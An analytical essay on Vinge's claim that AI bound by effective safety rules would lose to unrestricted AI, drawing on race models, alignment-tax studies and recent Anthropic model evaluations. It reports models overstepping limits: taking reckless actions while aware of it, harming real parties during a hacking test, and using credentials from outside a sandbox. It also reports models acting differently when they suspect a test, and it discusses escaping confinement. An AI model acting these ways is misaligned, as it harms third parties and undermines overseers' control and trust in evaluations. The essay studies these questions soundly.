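# Vinge's claim that AI with effective built-in rules would lose to unfettered AI

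## What Vinge wrote in 1993 and what he was answering

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) was a mathematician and computer scientist at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In a 1993 paper, he considered how people might keep control of machines more intelligent than themselves. One answer was to build rules into the machine's mind. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to work would make the machine clearly less able than a similar one without them. Because people compete with one another, they would favour the machines without rules, which were more dangerous. He made this argument in a single sentence, which exists in two wordings that differ enough to change what would count as evidence against it.

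Built-in rules here are restrictions that form part of a machine's own decision-making. Laws that bind the machine's owner don't count, nor do locks on the room where the machine stands. The best-known example is the set of three laws, in order of priority, that Isaac Asimov gave his robots in stories he began publishing in the 1940s. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two.

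### The symposium and the forecast

Vinge gave the paper at VISION-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored in Westlake, Ohio, on 30 and 31 March 1993. In the foreword to the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), the organisers explain that they wanted speculative ideas about the far future, of the kind that might lead to breakthroughs in the next century. They looked for keynote speakers who had made major contributions in two fields. Vinge qualified as a scientist and a novelist. Another speaker, Hans Moravec, was a roboticist who had also proposed ways of using tethers in space transport. (The speakers later disagreed, on a panel, about whether advanced machines would compete with each other at all.)

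In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge wrote that he expected intelligence greater than human within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He based the forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He saw four routes: a computer that "wakes up", a large network that does so together with its users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Minds that arose by any of these routes could create still more intelligent ones, in less time at each step, until no earlier model of the world applied. Vinge called this event the Singularity. He had been writing about it for a decade, and his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists an opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* as his first attempt at it in print.

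Vinge acknowledged the British statistician I. J. Good as a predecessor. Good had written in the 1960s that a machine able to surpass any person at every intellectual task could design even better machines. It would be the last invention that people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge thought Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Built-in rules are one way of trying to meet Good's condition about control.

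### How Vinge arrived at built-in rules

Vinge's sentence on rules appears in the section "Can the Singularity be Avoided?". He begins the section by allowing that the Singularity may never happen. Single neurons might compute far more than most researchers assumed, in which case computers were much further behind the brain than they seemed. Or critics of machine thought, such as the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, might be right.

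Vinge writes that if the Singularity can happen, it will, because of competition. He argues that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage so compelling that a law or custom against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He expects progress to continue even if every government in the world understands the threat and is in deadly fear of it.

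If Vinge is right about this, a ban will fail, but people might still build the machines and keep them harmless. On this point Vinge was answering Eric Drexler, an engineer whose book *Engines of Creation* (1986) had made the idea of nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) widely known. Drexler agreed that superhuman machines would arrive soon and that they threatened the human status quo. But according to Vinge's summary, he held that people could embed such machines in rules or physical confinement, then examine the results and use them safely. Vinge describes this as Good's machine "with a dose of caution". His one-sentence summary doesn't say what the rules would be, though he gives Asimov's as an example.

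Vinge uses "confinement" for both parts of the proposal, physical isolation and built-in rules, and argues that it is "intrinsically impractical". He rejects physical isolation because a mind that thought far faster than its keepers would eventually find some advice to give them that set it free. He is slightly less firm about built-in rules, writing "I think" rather than "I argue". He thinks that if the rules were "strict enough to be safe", the machine they governed would be "clearly inferior to the unfettered versions" in ability. He adds in brackets that human competition would therefore favour the development of "those more dangerous models".

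In the NASA text, Vinge still calls the Asimov dream "a wonderful one". He asks the reader to imagine a willing slave a thousand times as capable as its owner. It could grant any wish that was safe ("whatever that means") and would need only a thousandth of its time to do so. The result would be a universe that people never really understood, full of benevolent gods, and he says one of his own wishes might be to become one of them.

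The machine in these lines obeys rules like Asimov's and is far more capable than its owner, so in the sentence before them Vinge seems not to have meant that rules would make a machine useless. He compares the restricted machine with its unfettered version, which is best understood as an otherwise identical machine without the rules. The ability gap is how much worse the restricted machine does on the tasks its users care about. That gap could be small compared with the difference in ability between either machine and a human, and an owner with no rivals might never notice it. It becomes a problem when someone else can have the unfettered version.

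After rejecting built-in rules, the last safeguard he considers, Vinge asks how bad things could get if the Singularity can be neither prevented nor confined. He answers "pretty bad" and names human extinction as one possibility. He writes that people may still influence the outcome, because they start the process and small choices at the start may matter, as they do with an avalanche. Most of his practical suggestions concern what he calls intelligence amplification, meaning computer tools and networks that extend human minds.

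### "Safe" and "effective"

The wording quoted so far appears on page 16 of the NASA proceedings and in the copy on Vinge's own website. The more familiar wording, "any rules strict enough to be effective", comes from a revision. Stewart Brand had invited Vinge to write about the Singularity for the magazine *Whole Earth Review*. According to Brand's introduction to Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge replied that he had just presented a paper on the subject, and later revised it and sent it along. The contents list of *Whole Earth Review* (1993) places the article on page 88 of the Winter issue.

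The two versions were published at almost the same time. The catalogue entry for NASA's *Vision 21* (1993) dates the proceedings to 1 December 1993, and a transcription of the magazine article dates the issue to 10 December. Brand's account shows that Vinge first wrote "safe" and later changed it to "effective".

| Version | Date | Wording | Names Asimov's Laws | Calls the dream "wonderful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
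| NASA proceedings, and Vinge's own web page | March 1993, in print December 1993 | "strict enough to be safe" | Yes | Yes |
| Magazine article by Vinge, in transcription | Winter 1993 | "strict enough to be effective" | No | No |
| Longer revised text | Copyright 1993, otherwise undated | "strict enough to be effective" | Yes | Yes |
| Reprint in an anthology | 2013, with comments from 2003 | "strict enough to be effective" | Yes | No |

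That transcription is the source for the magazine wording. A second copy of Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), on a Carnegie Mellon University site, has the same text and the same typing errors ("predic ted", "mi ght"), so it isn't independent evidence. The word "effective" is still fairly certain, because every revised version has it. It is less certain that the magazine left out Asimov's Laws. The 2013 reprint follows the magazine text closely at this point but includes the Laws in brackets, so either the transcriber dropped them, or Vinge or an editor put them back later.

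The longer revised text, Vinge's *The Singularity* (1993), is the hardest version to place in order. It shares small changes with the magazine article, such as "locked" at home where the NASA text has "confined", but it also retains whole passages that the article lacks. It may be the full revision that Vinge cut down for the magazine, or a later combination of the article and the NASA text. It was probably in circulation by 1998, because a Czech translation from that year, Vinge's *Singularita* (1993), has a matching heading.

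The change of adjective matters because the two words mean different things. "Safe" means that people come to no harm from the machine, while rules are "effective", on the plainest reading, if the machine does what they require. A machine could follow a rule without fail and still do great damage because whoever wrote the rule overlooked something. For example, a rule that makes a superhuman machine unable to lie to its operators is effective, but the machine could still ruin them while answering every question truthfully.

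The two wordings differ less in context. Vinge presents built-in rules as an approach to confinement, and rules that are effective as confinement would have to make the machine harmless. Nothing in the revised texts suggests that he meant to change his claim. But a reader who sees the sentence on its own will probably take "effective" in the ordinary sense, and the word "any" then makes the claim very broad. A single rule that a machine reliably obeyed without losing ability would refute it. The same example would not refute the NASA wording unless the rule was also enough to make a superhuman machine safe, which is much harder to show. The NASA wording is the better guide to Vinge's argument, because Drexler had promised safety.

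Both wordings contain the phrase "strict enough", so both describe a threshold. Vinge claims only that rules strict enough to be effective make a machine less capable, and he could accept that many mild rules do not.

### What he added later

Vinge's 2003 comments on the essay appear in *Technological Singularity* (2013), a reprint in the anthology *The Transhumanist Reader*. He still found the range from 2005 to 2030 reasonable. He now considered the strongest argument against the Singularity to be that people might build powerful enough hardware but never master the software. He did not comment on the sentence about rules.

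His main addition on danger was to distinguish a hard takeoff, in which the transition to superhuman control takes only a few hundred hours, from a soft takeoff, which takes decades, perhaps more than a century, and leaves time for planning and experiment. He wrote that the most nightmarish hard takeoff might come from an arms race between two states, each with its own "manhattan project" for superhuman power. The last few hours of the race might then include the equivalent of decades of espionage, with all human judgment surrendered to some very destructive goals.

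In the 1993 sentence, competition leads rivals to leave the rules out because the machine does better without them. Competition also causes the harm in the arms race, but there rivals lose control because events move too fast for them. That could happen even if built-in rules didn't make the machine less capable.

Two sets of notes for later talks don't discuss built-in rules either. Vinge (2005), speaking at the Accelerating Change conference, again listed a military arms race among the ways a hard takeoff might begin, along with an innocent experiment and a marketing success. He saw "very good arguments" that banning forms of research is futile, and he put his hopes in intelligence amplification. He also passed on an objection he thought valid, from his friend Mike Gannis, that humans carry millions of years of "bloody baggage" while machines designed from scratch could be much less destructive.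 Vinge had made the same point in the magazine article, where he wrote that a creature built from nothing "might possibly be a much more benign entity" than one with an evolutionary past of fang and talon. So he did not assume that a machine without rules must be hostile, and his claim about rules requires only that it be more dangerous than the same machine with them.

In a talk to an AI conference, Vinge (2010) compared the coming change to the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms about half a billion years ago. He asked what the unit of natural selection would be in the new era, and thought this might be the most important question for anyone hoping to be optimistic about it. So he was still thinking about selection among competing minds, though he does not connect it with rules in the notes.

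### Two premises and a conclusion

In the NASA wording, Vinge's argument comes to this:

1. Built-in rules strict enough to keep a superhuman machine safe would make it clearly less able than its unfettered version.
2. Human competition favours the development of the more able machine.
3. Human competition would therefore favour the development of unfettered machines, which are the more dangerous ones.

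The conclusion follows if the second premise holds even where the more able machine is also the more dangerous. Vinge asserts both premises in one sentence. His earlier claim that no law or custom can hold back an advance in automation gives the second some support. But accepting built-in rules means giving up only the ability gap, rather than the whole advance as under a ban, and Vinge describes the size of that gap only with the word "clearly". He does not discuss a law that would require such rules of everybody. His reasoning about bans would apply to it, since a country or company that ignored the law would gain whatever advantage the others had given up.

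Vinge offers no separate proof of the first premise. He supports it only with "I think", whereas he had at least a thought experiment against physical isolation. He names no task at which a machine bound by Asimov's Laws would do worse than one without them, and he does not explain why rules that block harmful acts must also interfere with harmless ones.

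## Whether effective rules make a machine less able

Vinge's first premise is that rules strict enough to keep a superhuman machine safe would leave it clearly less able than its unfettered version. "Ability" here could mean what a machine could do if nothing stopped it, what its rules permit, or how useful it is to its owner. A rule can affect each of these differently. For example, a locksmith who has sworn never to break into a house still knows how to do it. The oath rules out some jobs, but it probably brings in customers.

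### Why some loss is almost certain

If ability means what the rules permit a machine to do, the premise that effective rules reduce it is nearly trivial. Suppose a machine chooses among plans scored by how well they do the task. A rule removes some plans and adds none, so the best permitted plan can't score higher than the best plan overall.

For example, the owner of a chemical plant asks a machine to cut costs and scores each plan by the money it saves, in thousands of dollars a day. The best plan scores 100 but drains waste into a river at night. The best plan that the machine's rules permit scores 94, so the ability gap is 6.

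The gap exists only because breaking the rule doesn't lower the score. If dumping waste costs the plant an average of 20 a day in fines, the dumping plan is worth 80. An unfettered machine would then also choose the plan worth 94, and the gap would be zero. The gap is also zero whenever the best plan is harmless, as it usually is when someone wants a letter translated.

The inequality compares the best plans that exist, and a real machine may not find them. A rule that steers a machine away from thousands of bad plans could help it do better than an unfettered one by leaving it more time to find a good plan. But with enough time to search, the unfettered machine would catch up, so this exception gives Vinge's critics little support. Vinge wrote that the restricted machine would be "clearly inferior", and the dispute is over whether the gap is closer to 6 or to 60.

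### How the gap could become large

Asimov's story "Little Lost Robot" (1947) shows how a rule against harm can get in the way of harmless work. Physicists at a space station sometimes have to work in gamma radiation that is safe for a person for half an hour but can destroy a robot's brain. Because the First Law also forbids robots to let a person come to harm, the nearest robot rushes in to pull out any physicist who steps into the radiation. Either the rescue succeeds and the work stops, or the station loses an expensive robot. When the staff argue that the work is safe, the robots reply that a person might forget the time and stay too long. Ordering the robots to stay back doesn't help, because the First Law outranks obedience. The station eventually obtains a few robots whose First Law forbids only active harm.

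The strict robots interrupt the work because their law makes them act whenever they can't be certain that the physicist is safe. Any rule that covers risks as well as certain harms will have some effect like this. Suppose the plan worth 94 at the chemical plant has one chance in a thousand of causing a leak that injures somebody. A rule that tolerates only one chance in a million excludes it, and the best plan left may be worth 60. The gap grows from 6 to 40, even though the excluded plan would have injured nobody 999 times out of a thousand.

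The robots with the weakened rule are more dangerous. Asimov's robot psychologist, Susan Calvin, points out that one of them could drop a heavy weight above a person, knowing it was quick enough to catch it, and then choose to let it fall. Later, one of these robots attacks her. In the story, as in Vinge's reasoning, a strict rule obstructs the work, and people who need the work done replace the rule with a laxer one. The story is fiction, so it is not evidence about real machines.

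The case that effective rules would make a machine much less able is strongest for superhuman machines. They could do more damage than ordinary ones, so a safe rule would have to allow less risk. Their most valuable plans would also tend to be ones no person would have thought of, which would be the hardest for people to check. A rule that let the machine act only on plans its operators understood would remove much of the reason for having the machine. If the operators had to approve each step, a machine that thought a thousand times faster than they did would spend nearly all its time waiting.

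Some restrictions make a machine safer by making it less capable. *Controlling Super-Intelligent Machines* describes a law in Gregory Benford's science fiction story "Me/Days" that requires people to erase a superintelligent machine's memory after each job, so that it never learns enough to be dangerous. The erasure would also keep the machine from getting better at its job through experience.

### Tools, services and ambiguous laws

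Asimov didn't think of the Laws as a handicap. In a 1981 essay for the magazine *Compute!*, he compared them to what people expect of any good tool, which should be safe to use, do its job and last. A knife with a handle cuts at least as well as a bare blade, and nearly everyone would rather own it. Language models provide some evidence for this objection, in which ability means usefulness. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to those of one with 175 billion, because the researchers had trained the smaller model to follow instructions.

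That training taught the model to do what its users wanted, much as a knife's handle serves the person holding it. Vinge's argument concerns cases where the owner wants something that conflicts with safety. A handle doesn't stop anyone from stabbing a neighbour, and a knife that could prevent this would need a way to distinguish people from food. So Asimov's comparison works for rules that protect the user from accidents, but it is weak for rules that protect everybody else.

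Eric Drexler, whose proposal Vinge was answering in 1993, later gave a different reason to expect only a small gap in ability between limited and unlimited AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each performing a bounded task with limited time and resources. Some of the services would develop new ones. Together they could outperform people at every task, although no single machine would pursue long-range goals of its own. On this view the limits remove little useful ability, because the tasks customers want done are already bounded. A customer who wants a bridge designed, for example, doesn't need a machine with long-range goals.

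The writer Gwern Branwen had argued against a similar idea in the essay "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" (2016). He expected systems that act on their own to beat systems that only advise, because they can choose what to try next and learn from the result. Recent products have moved some way toward acting on their own. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5 had converted a program of 50 million lines in a day, work that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. A sister model, Claude Mythos 5, did genomics research largely on its own for more than a week. Both jobs had a defined end, so they still fit Drexler's picture. But a person who insisted on approving every step would have lost most of the time the machine saved, so supervising how the machine does a task still takes time even when the task is bounded.

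Other critics think fixed rules fail because they are ambiguous. *Controlling Super-Intelligent Machines* points out that a machine must decide what a human being is before it can obey the First Law. It might decide that it is human itself, or that most people aren't. The essay credits the satirist John Sladek with eleven ways a robot could misread the Laws. Roger Clarke (1993) treated Asimov's stories as a thought experiment in design and concluded that they disproved their own premise, that a set of rules can reliably control robots.

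These critics dispute that rules would be effective. Vinge's premise is that effective rules would make a machine less able, which could be true even if nobody ever managed to write such rules. But ambiguity can also widen the gap in ability between a machine with rules and one without. An obvious way to fix an ambiguous rule is to make the machine treat every doubtful case as forbidden, or every doubtful creature as human, and this excludes many harmless plans.

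### Measurements of the alignment tax

Researchers have measured part of this loss in language models. They call it the alignment tax, meaning the performance, time or money lost by making a model behave as intended. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Tiansheng Huang and colleagues studied reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They found that training these models to refuse harmful requests restored their safety but made them worse at reasoning problems that had nothing to do with the refusals.

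In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025), Yihao Xue and Baharan Mirzasoleiman found that the loss was avoidable. They kept the original model fixed and trained only a small set of additional parameters on examples of refusals. The resulting models were about as safe as ones retrained in full, and they kept their reasoning ability on four benchmarks covering mathematics, science and coding. So the loss that Huang and colleagues found seems to have come largely from the method of training, which changed parts of the model that didn't need to change. In both papers, "safe" means that a model declines harmful requests, which is much less than Vinge meant by the word.

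### One model, two products

The closest commercial match to Vinge's comparison is the pair of Anthropic products already mentioned, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model at the same price. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to everyone, with separate AI systems called classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor's. When a classifier detects one, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is notified. Mythos 5 comes without the cybersecurity classifiers, and at launch only a small group of security specialists and infrastructure providers could use it.

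Anthropic reported that the classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that in the others Fable 5 performed "effectively the same" as Mythos 5. Most customers would therefore rarely notice a gap, but someone hired to find weaknesses in a client's network by breaking into it would notice one at once. In tests where the classifiers blocked requests outright, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive cybersecurity tasks. Most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, also went to the weaker model, because Anthropic had chosen broad safeguards to release Fable 5 sooner.

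*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes two ways that outside testers scored Fable 5. Some tried to score it "pure", leaving out the effect of the weaker model, while others scored the product as customers would use it, including refusals. Neither group could test Mythos 5 because it was not on public sale, so the comparison between the two models depends on Anthropic's own figures.

Anthropic published both scores for the next versions. The blogger paddo (2026) reproduces them in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in fields such as physics simulation and formal proof, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, a gap of 5.1 points, or between three and four tasks. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the gap could have arisen by chance. But Anthropic attributes it to the tasks on which its cybersecurity safeguards intervened.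 According to paddo, none of the 66 tasks involved cybersecurity. If both are right, false alarms caused the whole gap, like the interrupted work in Asimov's story.

Fable 5 had scored 42.0% on the same test, so the safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score by much less than it had risen since the previous version. False alarms also seem to be getting rarer. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the number of blocked requests fell by about 55% from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 in Anthropic's early tests, and that the company judged the new safeguards equally robust. If that judgement is right, much of the earlier gap came from imprecise rules rather than from strictness itself.

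### Rules around a model and rules in its mind

Built-in rules, as defined earlier, form part of a machine's own decision-making, and it's debatable whether Fable's classifiers do. A classifier is a separate system that intervenes regardless of what the main model would have decided, which makes it resemble an external control. But customers buy the model, the classifiers and the substitute model as one product, and the classifiers are part of how that product decides what to do. The distinction hardly matters for measuring the gap that customers experience.

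Vinge's premise is that effective rules make a machine less able, but the ability lost to classifiers probably overstates what a model would lose to a rule that it applies with its own judgement. A classifier that understands less than the model will stop work that the model could have recognised as harmless. The safeguards may even make the product less safe. paddo quotes Anthropic's finding that Fable 5.1 with its safeguards measured slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the substitute models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused.

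That finding also shows that Mythos is not unfettered in Vinge's sense. It lacks some of the outer safeguards, but its training has given it habits of refusal and restraint, which are much closer to rules built into a mind. These habits are not reliable. Anthropic wrote in its report on Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internal workings indicated it was aware of overstepping.

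The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with its cybersecurity safeguards off and internet access on. The model was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs it went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Whatever rules its training had given it were not strict enough to make it safe, so the small gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on ordinary work doesn't show how much ability a model would lose under rules that were strict enough.

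### Better behaviour with more ability

Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did much better on a related test. Anthropic put it in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off, with gaps deliberately left for a model to exploit. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model.

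Its ability rose at the same time. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said it roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 in searches for flaws in the Firefox browser. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, called it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. (Anthropic had the chance to edit METR's summary, and some of the evidence came from the company.)

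This is good evidence that developers can make a model more capable and better behaved at once. It doesn't measure the ability gap, which is the difference between Mythos 5.2 and an otherwise identical model with no inclination to stay in its sandbox. That model might find still more bugs, or finish some tasks faster by taking what it needed from outside the sandbox. In the chemical plant example, the two scores could rise from 100 and 94 one year to 200 and 180 the next, and the gap between them would still grow from 6 to 20.

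The 3.1% figure may also make the model look better than it is. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. In a separate set of audits, investigators examined the model's internal activity for signs that it thought it was being tested and let this affect a substantive choice. They found such signs in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, according to the blogger cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. It is unlikely to explain the whole fall from 39% to 3.1%, but nobody can say how much of the fall would remain if the model believed the setting was real.

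### How far this bears on superhuman machines

The measurements cast doubt on the idea that restrictions always make a machine much less able. Where researchers found a large loss of ability, better training or more precise classifiers often reduced it, and there is some reason to expect further reductions. A more capable machine should be better at telling harmless plans from harmful ones, so if it applied a rule using its own judgement, it would reject fewer plans by mistake. Asimov's robots, for example, might not have interfered with the physicists if they had been better at judging how long people stay in radiation.

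But a superhuman machine could also do far more damage with each mistake, so less risk is tolerable. The gap depends on whether the machine's judgement or the safety standard it has to meet changes faster, and tests on current models reveal little about the safety standard. Anthropic's arrangement also relies on a weaker but adequate substitute. A customer loses little when a dangerous request is passed to Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.8 can do most of the work. The customer would lose much more if they needed a superhuman answer and the next-best system were no better than a person.

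Vinge's premise concerns rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe, and no one has shown that any existing model's rules meet that standard. The gap of about five points on Terminal-Bench comes from a much weaker form of protection, and a stricter form built with the same methods would widen it. Better methods might reduce the loss of ability, as they did for refusal training. Vinge was right to expect some loss, but he had no good grounds for confidence that it would be clear to users, and the evidence since then doesn't settle the question for machines more capable than people.

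## Why competition might favour the less restricted machine

At the 1993 symposium's panel discussion, the moderator, Geoffrey Landis, asked what purpose in life computers would have once they were smarter than people. Hans Moravec answered, "Competing against each other." In the transcript that NASA printed with the proceedings, he then described companies that automate every job, from the president's to the factory worker's, and pay taxes that support a retired human race. The companies would compete first for people's money and later for territory in space.

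Myron Krueger, one of the founders of virtual reality, asked why the machines would have to compete. He doubted that any two existing companies were purely adversaries, and he pointed out that computers have no drive to reproduce. Moravec replied that the companies that expand most come to dominate, whatever drives their computers have. Krueger still suspected that the computers would cooperate unless people programmed them to compete. Vinge then said that the first successful robots would probably be those whose creators had a motive to make them competitive.

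Vinge's answer is that a machine doesn't need to want to win if its makers do, and his sentence about rules also refers to "human" competition. Krueger's remark about companies is a better objection, because makers who aren't pure adversaries might agree to keep the rules in their machines. Moravec conceded that restraint of trade may suit everyone in a closed market, but he thought it would end once a frontier opened, because a company that chose to spread faster could then outgrow the others.

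Vinge added that competition can take gentler forms. Bacteria pass genes to one another, so a successful trait can spread without the losers dying out. In a 1996 essay, he hoped that superhuman minds would compete in this way, with the losers continuing to take part. This wouldn't protect built-in rules, though, because a company that survived by copying its rival's unfettered machine would have given up the rules.

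Thirty years after the panel, Dan Hendrycks combined arguments much like Moravec's and Vinge's in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He expects companies to give AI agents goals and side-constraints, such as "don't break the law". A less responsible company might weaken this to "don't get caught breaking the law". He argues that agents with weaker constraints will generally do better "because they have more options". Such an agent may seldom break the law, but it gains whenever doing so is useful and nobody notices. Companies and governments then adopt the most effective agents to beat their rivals.

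### When a buyer would choose the unfettered machine

Hendrycks's agent does better at the task its user sets, but whether the user ends up better off depends on who bears the losses when something goes wrong. A buyer who cares only about their own returns will prefer the unfettered machine if its extra ability is worth more to them than the extra losses they expect to bear because it is more dangerous.

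In the chemical plant example, the unfettered machine scored $100,000 a day and the restricted one $94,000. Suppose the unfettered machine also causes an average of $20,000 a day in damage that its score leaves out. If the owner pays for all of it, the unfettered machine is worth only $80,000 a day, and the owner buys the restricted one. But if $18,000 of the damage falls on towns downstream, the owner bears only $2,000, values the unfettered machine at $98,000 and buys it. The $18,000 is an external cost, meaning harm to people other than those who build, buy or use the machine. The owner gains $4,000 a day from this choice, while the owner and the towns together lose $14,000.

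Vinge's second premise, that competition favours the more able machine, doesn't hold for every dangerous machine. The choice would reverse if a court made the owner pay for the damage, or if engineers narrowed the gap from 6 to 1. Customers can also penalise a careless developer. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a chance that the public discovers a team's disregard for safety, in which case nobody adopts its product and the team earns nothing.

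These remedies weaken as machines become more powerful. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so other people bear any damage beyond that, however strict the law is. A disaster that killed everyone would kill the buyer too, but a selfish buyer would count only their own death among the billions.

A rival can also change the owner's decision. Suppose the plant's owner bears 8 of the damage instead of 2. The unfettered machine is then worth 92 and the restricted one 94, so the owner keeps the rules. Now a rival with an unfettered machine cuts its prices, and the owner loses 5 a day in sales. The restricted machine is now worth only 89, so the owner would do better to remove the rules, provided that this wins the sales back. Competitive pressure thus leads the owner to give up a precaution that was worth having until a rival did without it.

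### A race between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the same pressure among teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster, which every team counts as a total loss.

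If a team's score is its capability minus its safety, a team with capability 1.0 and safety 0.5 scores 0.5, while a weaker but less careful rival with capability 0.8 and safety 0.1 scores 0.7. The rival wins, and the chance of avoiding disaster is only 0.1.

The stronger team wouldn't stay at 0.5, though, if it knew what its rival could do. Suppose each team regards the other's success as no better than a disaster. The weaker team would then give up all its precautions if that let it win, which would raise its score to 0.8. To stay ahead, the stronger team has to cut its safety to 0.2. In equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its choice alone, the most capable team wins whenever teams know at least their own capabilities. The danger in the model comes mainly from the leader, which could most easily take precautions but gives up most of them to keep its lead.

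Less hostility between teams makes the race safer. If each team thought a rival's success only half as bad as a disaster, the leader in this example could keep its safety at 0.4. The weaker team would have nothing to gain from overtaking it, because doing so would mean cutting its own safety to 0.2.

Armstrong and colleagues also varied the number of teams and what the teams know. The table applies their formulas to a race in which capabilities range evenly from 0 to 2 and losing is as bad as a disaster.

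| What each team knows | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually means more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. In that case only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals. More surprisingly, knowing where the teams stand can increase the danger, because a leader that sees a rival close behind knows that a small cut in safety will decide the race. A team that doesn't know its position has little reason to think so.

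This model assumes Vinge's first premise, because each unit of safety reduces capability by one unit. In *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter objected that teams need some safety for their AI to be effective at all. That is a fair criticism of the model at very low levels of safety, but it applies only to the precautions that the developer itself needs.

In the model, the size of the ability gap between restricted and unrestricted machines also matters. When losing is as bad as a disaster and teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes every precaution if its lead is at least as large as the ability it would give up for complete safety. If better methods halved that loss of ability, half the lead would be enough. A small gap could therefore be decisive between two level developers, though it could be harmless if one were far ahead.

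### When careless play spreads

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses a different kind of model, in which developers imitate whichever strategy earns more. Two teams work through a series of rounds towards a large prize. A team that ignores safety moves faster but may suffer a setback and lose everything it has gained.

Suppose careless teams move 1.5 times as fast as careful ones and have a 60% chance of a setback. In a short race, where the prize far outweighs any income along the way, two careful teams get an average of about 0.5 each, if the whole prize at a careful pace is worth 1. Two careless teams get about 0.3 each. If a careless team faces a careful one, the careless team gets about 0.6 and the careful team about 0. Each team therefore does better by being careless, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that everyone be careful.

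At that speed, Han and colleagues found that private and common interests conflicted when the chance of a setback was between 33% and 78%. Below 33%, carelessness spread and made the teams better off, because the extra speed was worth the risk. Above 78%, careful play prevailed. These boundaries are based only on the teams' own payoffs, so harm to outsiders would make carelessness undesirable at lower risks too.

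Careful teams also outperformed careless ones in long races, where steady income mattered more than a distant prize. This was true even at the 60% risk that favoured careless teams in a short race. Vinge's premise is therefore more plausible for a contest to build the first superhuman machine than for ordinary competition among companies that sell to the same customers year after year.

A more recent model gives another reason to doubt that competition always favours danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms keep racing indefinitely if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace, whereas in the model of Armstrong and colleagues ignorance made the race safer. The results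 probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety only once, while firms that hold back over a long period need to see that their rivals are doing the same.

In both Han's model and Fudenberg and Koh's, then, enough danger to the competitors themselves can stop the race. But the competitors must recognise the danger and respond to it, which people may not do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a version of the race. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps but raised their risk of a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

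The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. A player's general attitude to risk did not predict unsafe choices either. In unplanned further analyses, covering 338 participants, people were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so, and this held in every version of the analysis. The evidence that falling behind made people less careful was weaker, because race position had a statistically significant effect in only one of the two fullest versions. People playing a short game may behave differently from a company's board, but the results fit Vinge's view that rivals influence each other's precautions.

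### Agreements that could change the outcome

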